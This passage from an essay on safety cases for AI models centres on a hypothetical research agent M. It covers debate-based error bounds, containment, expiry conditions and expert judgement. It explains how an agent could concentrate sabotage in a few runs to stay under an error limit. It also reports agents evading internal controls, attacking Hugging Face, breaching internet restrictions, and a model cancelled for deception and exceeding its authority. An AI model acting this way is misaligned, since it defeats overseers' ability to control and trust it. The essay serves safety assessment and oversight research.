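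An inability argument for a leading model would therefore rest mainly on the model's lack of stealth, and the CrowdStrike example suggests that severe harm may not require much stealth. The argument is still useful for weaker models. The company might use it for the model that monitors M, for example, if that model is much less capable.

### Allowing a small share of bad outputs

The company could instead accept that M will sometimes misbehave, and argue that it can't do so often enough to cause a disaster. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an argument might work for an AI research agent. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the datacentre.

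Developers train the agent by having two models debate. One breaks its answer into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. The aim is to design the rewards so that both do best by being honest. The safety case then depends on four claims:

1. Training has brought the two models close to an equilibrium, where neither could earn much more by changing its strategy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
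3. Continued training during deployment keeps the share below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome while staying within that limit.

This kind of limit would be more useful to the company than a rate measured on a clean sample. It would come from an argument about what training rewards, so it could apply even to a model that chooses when to misbehave.

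But nobody can yet support all four claims. The first needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the models aren't avoiding high-reward strategies to stop training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for obtaining this evidence but no reliable method. The second claim fails if a model can win with a false argument whose flaw neither side could feasibly find, or if human judges make systematic mistakes. In their diagram of the safety case, Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box blank where they have only a hunch, and developers writing real safety cases should do the same.

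Even if the limit holds, it does little to constrain how the errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, the limit is 0.1%, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. The limit then allows an average of one bad action per run. If bad actions were independent, at most about 1 run in 9 million would contain ten or more. But an agent could pick one run in ten at random, take ten bad actions in it, and behave perfectly in the others. It would stay within the limit and sabotage a tenth of the papers. Training during the run should make this harder, but it can correct only the bad actions that the debate catches.

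For this reason, the argument works only where a few errors are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues use Paul Christiano's definition, under which a setting is low-stakes if the worst damage from a single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. If a bad decision costs at most $1,000 and developers retrain after every 500 decisions, the agent can do at most $500,000 of damage between retrainings. Retraining would come too late if a single decision could ruin the company.

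M has normal employee permissions and real chances to do serious harm, so the company would have to confine it before using this argument. Buhl and colleagues themselves say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Narrowing the deployment and letting the verdict expire

Confining M also replaces part of a claim about M with a claim about ordinary software, which an outsider can test. For example, if M has no password for the monitor's logs, an outsider can rerun an attempt to switch the logs off and see it fail.

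OpenAI took this approach in 2026 after its agents got past internal controls and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. It later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies heavily on containment during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

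OpenAI reported that this caused significant costs and delays, and estimated that its extra monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Containment can also fail. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A company that keeps M away from all its important code also loses much of the benefit of having M.

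The company can also limit how long its verdict lasts. Its claim about M already has an end date, but Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case also state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. This seems especially important for inability arguments, because developers are trying to improve many of the abilities that such arguments assume the model lacks.

For M, the approval could end when M passes a fourth stealth challenge, when it recognises the company's tests more often than a stated limit, or when the monitor raises an alert that nobody can explain. OpenAI has suggested or adopted similar rules. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI recommended thresholds for test recognition that would block further progress. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that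 a serious alert is a false alarm, which is a good rule because the work stops while there is unresolved doubt.

An expiry condition based on behaviour works only if someone can observe the behaviour, and a scheming model would try to avoid triggering it. A fixed date doesn't have this problem, but the company may depend on M by then and renew its approval without much thought. Someone outside the team that uses M should therefore decide whether to renew the approval.

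### Labelling a judgement as a judgement

Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on deployment. Such expert judgement is reasonable as long as readers can tell it apart from a measurement.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own view of the weakest parts of a case before reading the developer's. They graded evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation and avoided numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who did the grading found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the grades directly useful. A verdict should therefore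 include the reasons for a grade.

This option fails if the experts share the developer's incentives or each other's mistaken assumptions. It can also fail if people drop the label. "Our safety lead thinks that sabotage is unlikely" can easily become "we found that sabotage is unlikely" in a summary for the board. The label is harder to drop if the verdict names the person who gave it and records any dissent.

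### A verdict on M

The table shows how the company might set out its verdict on M, with invented results. A real version would name the judges.

| Subclaim | Artifact | What a rerun shows | Unchecked remainder | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M has no hidden objective | Search scripts, with 40 planted-behaviour models and 20 clean ones | The search finds nothing in M, 24 of the 40 planted objectives, and 2 false alarms | Unlisted objectives, and models that recognise an audit | Outside auditor: weak support |
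| M commits violations on at most 1 in 100,000 submitted tasks | 300,000 sampled tasks, M's outputs and the grader | The grader finds no violations | Violations the grader can't recognise, and opportunities too rare to sample | Outside statistician: good support for honest mistakes, little for deliberate sabotage |
| M would not use a real chance to do serious harm | Simulated opportunities | M behaves well in them | Whether M believed they were real | Company's safety lead: probably true, with one colleague dissenting |
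| No code merges without the monitor's approval | Proof about the merging software | The proof is valid | Whether the monitor approves only good code, and whether the proof describes the real software | Security engineer: strong support |
| These subclaims cover every way M could sabotage research | None | Nothing | Any route nobody thought of | Three reviewers, who each made their own list first |

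Below it, the company could write: "We approve M until 31 March for bug fixes in three named projects, with no access to the monitor or its logs. The approval ends earlier if anyone retrains M or if the monitor raises an alert that we can't explain within a day. We have not shown that M would behave well given a real opportunity. We are relying on the restrictions and on the safety lead's judgement."

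The company could also summarise the same evidence by saying that M passed all its alignment tests. That would be true, but it would leave out the last two columns, which a reader needs in order to disagree with the decision.

### Can a safety case for a very capable AI be good enough?

In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI companies probably won't be able to make high-assurance safety cases for very powerful AI if it arrives soon. He suggested a standard of less than 0.25% for the total existential risk a company causes over its lifetime. He put the chance that companies could meet such a standard below 20% if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

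The two obstacles are security and scheming. A company would probably have to protect its models' weights from the most capable governments. On scheming, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that nearly all the evidence would turn out favourable, and even then he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming only to about 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, a company would need a further argument with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1, for example that its safeguards would contain a scheming model. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that such safeguards could not reduce the risk even tenfold without too great a sacrifice.

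These figures are personal estimates, and he expects the result to depend heavily on each person's prior. But his argument doesn't require scheming to be likely. Even if there is an 80% chance that scheming is not a problem, a company may be unable to confirm that it isn't.

Greenblatt also expects companies to continue without adequate safety cases. Waiting for one could take many years and leave a company far behind its rivals. In many circumstances, he wouldn't want a relatively responsible company to pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the risks from others. He therefore values tests that could produce clear evidence of danger over tests useful only for completing a safety case.

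Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful about safety cases. They think better techniques could make their argument much stronger. They also think several independent arguments might add up to a decent case even if each has flaws, though that works only if the arguments don't share a flaw.

Part of the disagreement is about which safety standard to apply. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires only that a system be acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for letting M fix bugs in three projects could meet that standard long before anyone can show that a company's total existential risk is below 0.25%. Greenblatt's argument seems more convincing for powerful systems with broad access, where a company can't limit the damage by restricting what the system does.

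Events in 2026 only partly test Greenblatt's forecast. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's deception and tendency to exceed its authority. Safety concerns can therefore delay a leading company, but these delays are much shorter than the pause he had in mind. They also came after visible incidents, and he had allowed that clear evidence of danger could change what some companies do.

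### What developers and laws asked for in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a decision to let employees use M. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

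These guidelines come close to requiring a statement of what remains unchecked. Thezvi lists "residual risk completeness" among their headings, along with recorded dissents and approval by senior leaders. That suggests an internal account of the remaining risks, which a company could write without publishing. Thezvi would welcome the guidelines if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts that they would add up to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI and worries about relying on a list of risks, which raises the completeness problem again.

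OpenAI went further in publishing its failures on 16 September, when it released a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents, along with six reports. Its head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said that decisions about AI development need evidence outsiders can examine, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. But the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. They also cover only problems that somebody found, so they can't replace a list of what nobody could check.

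OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's risk processes apply to models released outside the company, but to internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. They might therefore not cover a model like M, which only employees use. The framework is also one company's account of its own compliance, so it doesn't establish whether the act or the code requires developers to disclose what they couldn't check.

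OpenAI later proposed that all leading developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass. A reviewer should ask the developer directly what it left unchecked, and treat a missing answer as part of what remains unchecked.
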